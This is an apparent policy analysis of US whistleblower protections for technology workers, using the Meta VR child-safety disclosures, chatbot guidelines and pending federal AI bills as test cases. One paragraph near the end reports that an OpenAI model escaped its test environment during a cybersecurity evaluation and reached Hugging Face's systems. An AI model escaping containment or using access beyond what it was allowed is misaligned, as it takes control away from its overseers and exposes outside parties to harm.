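California's Labor Code governs only employees whose contracts are under California law, according to LawAI, so it does not protect everyone who works for a Californian company. Sattizahn and Savage both gave Chicago as their home when they testified in 2025. This makes it a serious possibility that Illinois law applied to them, but it does not establish where either of them worked for Meta or which state's law their contracts named.

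Illinois law would have been less useful to Sattizahn. Until the end of 2024, the Illinois Whistleblower Act protected employees who refused to take part in illegal activity, or who disclosed a suspected breach of law to a government agency or in a court, hearing or legislative proceeding. Its provisions on disclosure did not mention complaints to managers, like those that preceded his dismissal. Illinois courts also let workers sue over dismissals that violate clear public policy, so he might have had a separate claim, though a less certain one.

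Illinois amended its act, effective 1 January 2025, to protect reports to supervisors. The amended act also protects good-faith warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety, whether or not the employer has broken a law. Sattizahn could have complained about the harm itself under that wording, but it took effect less than a year after Meta fired him.

New York had already made a similar change in 2022. Section 740 of its Labor Law protects employees, former employees and independent contractors who report a suspected breach of law, or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", to a supervisor or a public body, including Congress. LawAI says significant harm to even one person can be enough, compared with more than 50 under SB 53.

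Nothing suggests that either researcher worked in New York, so section 740 is only a comparison here. A court there would also have to decide whether sexual harassment in a virtual world is a danger to public health or safety. Arguing that it is would be much easier than arguing that it risks mass casualties, particularly when the victims are children. According to the Public Press, New York will also rely on section 740, a general law, to protect employees covered by its AI safety act, the RAISE Act.

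### The investor route and what it leaves out

Savage said that removing underage users would shrink the numbers Meta reports to shareholders. If she reasonably believed that those numbers misled investors, Sarbanes-Oxley could also have protected a report about them, whichever state she worked in.

The claim has weaknesses. A court would ask which published figure included the headset users, and whether removing the children would have changed it enough for an investor to care. Reality Labs brings in a very small share of Meta's revenue, so Meta could argue that even a large error about headsets was unimportant to its shareholders. Savage would also have had to show retaliation, and she described threats but no dismissal.

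These routes leave a gap for harm that is serious but lawful. No law clearly requires a company to ask its users about their feelings. If Sattizahn had objected only to the order to drop questions about emotional harm from his surveys, without mentioning COPPA, consumers or shareholders, his objection would have fallen outside SB 53, section 1102.5, Sarbanes-Oxley and the Illinois act as it then stood. Luskin points out that California's courts recognise a claim for wrongful discharge when a dismissal violates public policy. But they require the policy to rest on a constitution, a statute or a regulation, so a worker whose employer has chosen not to measure a harm would still struggle to use this claim.

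Contractors are more exposed because SB 53 and section 1102.5, both California laws, protect employees. A contractor may therefore be unprotected even when reporting a crime. LawAI thinks a court might be persuaded to treat a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract as an employee, but nobody can count on that before deciding whether to speak. The same gap could have affected Béjar and the staff of outside firms that allegedly held Meta's research data. One of those staff members might be the only person outside Meta who knew what the company had erased.

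## Would a broader AI law have protected them, and should the law be broader?

Contractors would have the same protection as employees under the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill that Grassley introduced in the Senate in May 2025. Three of its five co-sponsors, Blackburn, Hawley and Klobuchar, later took part in the hearing on Meta. The bill covers current and former workers in any job, at any business that pays them, so nobody would have to show that Meta is a frontier developer. A worker could report:

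- a breach of any federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI
- a failure to "appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology

As with older whistleblower laws, a reasonable belief is enough. The report may go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with the power to deal with the problem. The whistleblowers' disclosure of May 2025 went to Congress, the SEC and the FTC, all of which qualify. The press does not qualify, so the bill would not protect a worker for giving information to the Washington Post.

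### Applying the bill to the VR disclosures

The harm was probably serious enough. The federal civil service law uses the same threshold. In a 2008 case about the dismissed chief of the US Park Police, a federal appeals court told judges to consider how likely the harm is, how soon it may occur and how bad it would be. Sattizahn's survey found that users were already experiencing sexual advances, so the harm was real and current. Meta could argue that harassing someone's avatar does not endanger public health or safety, but that argument would be hard to make when the users are children.

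The link to AI is much weaker, because the bill covers only dangers that AI itself may pose and the alleged abusers were people. A lawyer for the researchers could point out that Meta's headsets use machine learning, for instance to track the wearer's hands, but hand tracking does not cause a stranger to proposition a child.

The bill's definitions are another obstacle. Four of its five descriptions of AI refer to an "artificial system", and that term excludes any "common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded". The bill gives word processors and map navigation as examples, and a headset sold in shops looks similar. The fifth description covers "a set of techniques, including machine learning" and does not mention artificial systems, so the researchers could argue that machine learning counts as AI in any product. A court might well reject that argument, because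 it would leave the exclusion with almost no effect.

They would have a better argument about the software that chooses what users see. The study that managers cancelled in April 2024 concerned Instagram content appearing in VR, and Instagram uses machine learning to recommend posts. If Sattizahn had reported that those recommendations were exposing young users to harmful material, AI would have been part of the cause. Haugen's disclosures make a stronger case, because some concerned the recommendation algorithms themselves. Meta could still reply that Instagram is a common commercial product.

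Sattizahn's COPPA complaint has a similar weakness. COPPA is a federal law, so he would not have had to show any danger, but the breach would have had to relate to AI. Collecting children's data through a headset does not obviously relate to AI, although using that data to train a model would.

The bill would therefore probably not have protected the VR disclosures, and a worker deciding whether to speak could not have relied on it. Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, is not limited to AI and would have helped Sattizahn more if California law governed his job.

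Even when AI is clearly the cause, the words "appropriately respond" give workers more to prove. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) points out that the civil service law has no such requirement. It warns that workers would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that an employer could point to any response, however cosmetic. Meta, for example, could have cited its parental controls and its nearly 180 approved studies. This objection is somewhat overstated, because the bill also protects a worker who reasonably but wrongly believes that the response was inadequate. Still, the bill does not define an appropriate response, and Congress would lose little by deleting the phrase, as Gitau and colleagues recommend.

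### Two cases in which AI is central

In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the guidelines were genuine, but said the examples allowing such conversations were erroneous and that it had removed them.

If an employee had reported the guidelines before Reuters did, and SB 53 had already been in force, the report would not have described a catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Meta would also have had to count as a frontier developer, and the employee would have needed one of the covered jobs. The employee could have used section 1102.5 only if they reasonably suspected that a law had been broken, and in mid-2025 it was unclear which law that would be. Since January 2026, a separate California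 law has required operators of companion chatbots to take reasonable measures to prevent the bots from telling known minors to engage in sexually explicit conduct. "Sensual" talk that stops short of this could still be lawful.

The federal bill would probably have protected the same report. The danger came from what the model was allowed to say, and a written policy permitting it would be good evidence that the company had not responded appropriately. Meta might argue that a chatbot inside Instagram is just AI embedded in a common product, but the employee would be complaining about the chatbot itself. Protection would be less certain if the employee made the report after Meta had removed the passages, since Meta could then say it had dealt with the problem.

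In the other case, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The Wall Street Journal identified the product as a planned "adult mode". OpenAI said her dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

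SB 53 had taken effect that month and applied to OpenAI, and an executive working on safety might have been a covered employee. However, her warning about children using a sexual product would not have met the act's threshold for catastrophic risk, so a claim under that part of the act would have failed.

Under the federal bill, her objection to the launch could have counted as a report to a supervisor about a danger from AI. OpenAI might have argued that it could not have failed to respond to a danger from a product it had not yet released. If her claim survived that argument, the rules of proof would have resembled California's, and the timing of her dismissal would have helped her. Gitau and colleagues would go further and presume retaliation whenever an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of a report, unless the employer can rebut the presumption. A lower threshold would give a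 court a reason to examine why OpenAI dismissed her, though it would not establish the reason.

### Arguments for a narrow law

Sunny Gandhi of Encode told the San Francisco Public Press that the law's protections had to balance public safety against companies' interest in their trade secrets. He also said that if too many people qualified, the number who might use the law unfairly "goes really high".

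A safety report can contain information that a competitor would pay for. Restricting who may receive reports protects that information more directly than a high threshold, which is a poor safeguard because a report that meets it, such as one about a model's ability to help make weapons, may reveal more secrets than a report about how a chatbot talks to children. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects a worker who gives documents to a rival or a newspaper.

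Companies do have reason to worry about Congress, which the federal bill lists as a recipient of workers' reports. Congress can publish what it receives, and Blumenthal read a Meta lawyer's private advice aloud at the hearing. Gandhi said AI companies did not want whistleblowers to get them "dragged in public", and the bill would make that more likely. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by requiring that technical secrets be handled confidentially, while still letting workers report ordinary harms.

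The concern about unfair claims depends more on the threshold. An employee who expects to be fired could raise a safety concern to make dismissal harder, and a "substantial and specific danger" threshold makes this easier than a rule about mass casualties would. The reasonable-belief requirement filters out some of these claims. An employer with good records should also defeat a weak case, but it would still have to pay lawyers. Gandhi gave no figures on how common abuse is. New York's section 740 has a similar threshold, so claims under it would be a useful test of this concern.

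A high threshold can also lead to abuse. If the law protects only warnings of catastrophe, an employee who has found a serious but smaller problem has a reason to exaggerate it.

Another argument for a narrow law is that officials would receive better-informed reports. Staff whose job is to assess catastrophic risks are more likely to recognise one, and an agency with few experts might struggle with complaints from everyone else. But this is a reason to restrict who may report, not to require that the danger be large. In the Meta cases, such a restriction would have excluded Savage and probably Haugen, although both had useful evidence.

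Outside evaluators, who test models before release, may know more about the dangers than most of a developer's own staff. Gitau and colleagues note that the federal bill might not cover these evaluators, because the developer they want to report does not employ them. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, told the Public Press that "the broadest possible scope" always gives the most protection to whistleblowers and people affected by the technology. She is right about protection, but her argument does not address the concern about costs.

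Perhaps the best argument for a narrow law is that ordinary harms are more often illegal already. Workers who report fraud, discrimination or the unlawful collection of children's data can often use existing laws, whereas a new technology might create a catastrophic danger that no legislature has addressed. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) applies similar reasoning to a federal clause that covers only breaches of law. He thinks it would add little, because California and other states already protect such reports, but he wants Congress to also protect reports of serious dangers that break no law.

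This argument works for Sattizahn's COPPA complaint, but not for his objection to the removal of survey questions about emotional harm, which broke no clear law, or for the chatbot guidelines in 2025. It also relies on a researcher or engineer knowing which statute the company may have broken. Sayidali and colleagues argue that someone who reasonably believes a model poses a grave danger should not have to identify a violation before telling the government.

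Lawmakers could instead make more of the harms illegal. As introduced, a 2026 Utah bill, the *AI Transparency Act*, would have required certain AI developers to publish and implement child protection plans, and it included whistleblower protections. If such a law also protected workers who reported that a company had broken its plan, they could report some threats to children without proving a catastrophe, but only threats the company had included in the plan.

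### Arguments for a lower threshold

Whistleblower lawyers Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg argue in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) that the harms of AI are much broader than the catastrophes SB 53 covers. They cite biased hiring algorithms, rising energy costs from data centres, and damage to children's mental health and education. But discrimination in hiring is generally illegal already, and a higher electricity bill is hard to describe as a danger to health or safety. The example of children's mental health best supports a lower threshold, because a product can do widespread damage without clearly breaking a law.

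Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student, gives the example of an employee who discovers that a chatbot creates emotional attachments and contributes to psychotic episodes. He thinks this would probably not meet SB 53's definition but would "certainly" be a substantial and specific danger under the federal bill. He is right that the thresholds differ, but "certainly" is too strong, because the employee would need evidence connecting the chatbot to the episodes and would have to reasonably believe that the company's response was inadequate.

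Sayidali and colleagues answer the charge of vagueness by noting that federal whistleblower law has used this threshold for decades and that courts have not required a catastrophe. New York and Illinois now apply similar wording to private employers. That helps answer a possible objection from companies that the federal precedents come from government, which has no competitors and less reason to fear lawsuits over ordinary management decisions. The Public Press compared SB 53 with laws for other dangerous industries and found it narrower than all of them. Its summary overstates the breadth of the aviation law, which mainly covers reports of breaches of air-safety rules, but the rule for railroad workers does cover lawful hazards. California's health care law likewise protects staff and patients who report unsafe care.

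A lower threshold would also help people who work on the most advanced models. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened if an employee had foreseen the escape and warned the government. To be protected under SB 53's catastrophe provision, the employee would have needed reasonable cause to expect harm above the act's threshold. The act lists evading a developer's control as one route to catastrophe, but an employee could foresee the escape without being able to estimate the damage.

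The federal bill would still require a prediction. "Specific" means the employee would have to identify what might go wrong and why it was reasonably likely, so a general fear of powerful AI would not qualify. But the employee would not have to estimate the number of victims. The case for the lower threshold is stronger because limits on recipients and the reasonable-belief rule address most of the companies' concerns more directly than a higher threshold would.

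### The federal proposals in December 2026

Congress has several proposals for regulating advanced AI, and they differ greatly in what workers could report.

| Proposal | What a worker could report | Position |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792 and H.R. 3460) | Breaches of federal law tied to AI, failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger, and security lapses | Congress has not passed it as a separate bill |
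| Senate Amendment 6115 | Nearly the same as the bill | Grassley and Coons proposed it for the annual defence bill in June 2026; its place in the final text is unconfirmed |
| Great American AI Act draft | A "violation of federal AI law" | A discussion draft that its sponsors released in June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | No whistleblower clause | In House committees when last reported, in September 2026 |

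Grassley's proposal has its best chance of becoming law as part of the defence bill, because Congress passes one every year. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). The bill's contents were still open to lobbying in early November, when banks and utilities wanted Congress to add an unrelated cybersecurity law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The original proposal already covers contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment improves on it by covering them.

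Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wrote the Great American AI Act draft, a much larger proposal. Its whistleblower clause covers employees and contractors but has no provision for reporting dangers that break no law, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The summary refers to violations of federal *AI* law, whereas Bullock describes the clause as covering violations of any federal law. The difference matters for child safety because COPPA is not an AI law. On either reading, a worker could have relied on the clause to report Meta's chatbot guidelines only by identifying a federal law that the guidelines broke. Bullock says Trahan's office has indicated that it may be willing to fix the clause.

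The draft would also have blocked, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. SB 53 is among the most exposed, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If the block extended to SB 53's whistleblower provisions, Californian workers would lose their protection for warning of catastrophic dangers that break no law, and would get no federal equivalent. A court might avoid that result by treating rules against retaliation as employment law.

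On 23 July 2026 Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the draft's core provisions on frontier models as a separate bill, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). They left out the whistleblower clause. The bill would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the government, but none of the nine sections described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) protects workers from retaliation. An employee who knew that a developer was hiding such an incident would have to rely on other laws for protection.

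The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as submitted to Congress, uses almost the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53, including the single-incident rule. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Those duties do not include whistleblower protection, and the bill expressly leaves states free to protect minors from harms caused by AI. SB 53's protection for warnings of catastrophe would therefore probably survive. Its protection for reporting breaches of its own transparency rules would be less useful if California could no longer enforce those rules, but section 1102.5 would cover reports that a company had broken the federal ones.

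*Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, wanted a committee to consider the bill in September and to add language on containing AI models. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee that month. If Congress has not passed it by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
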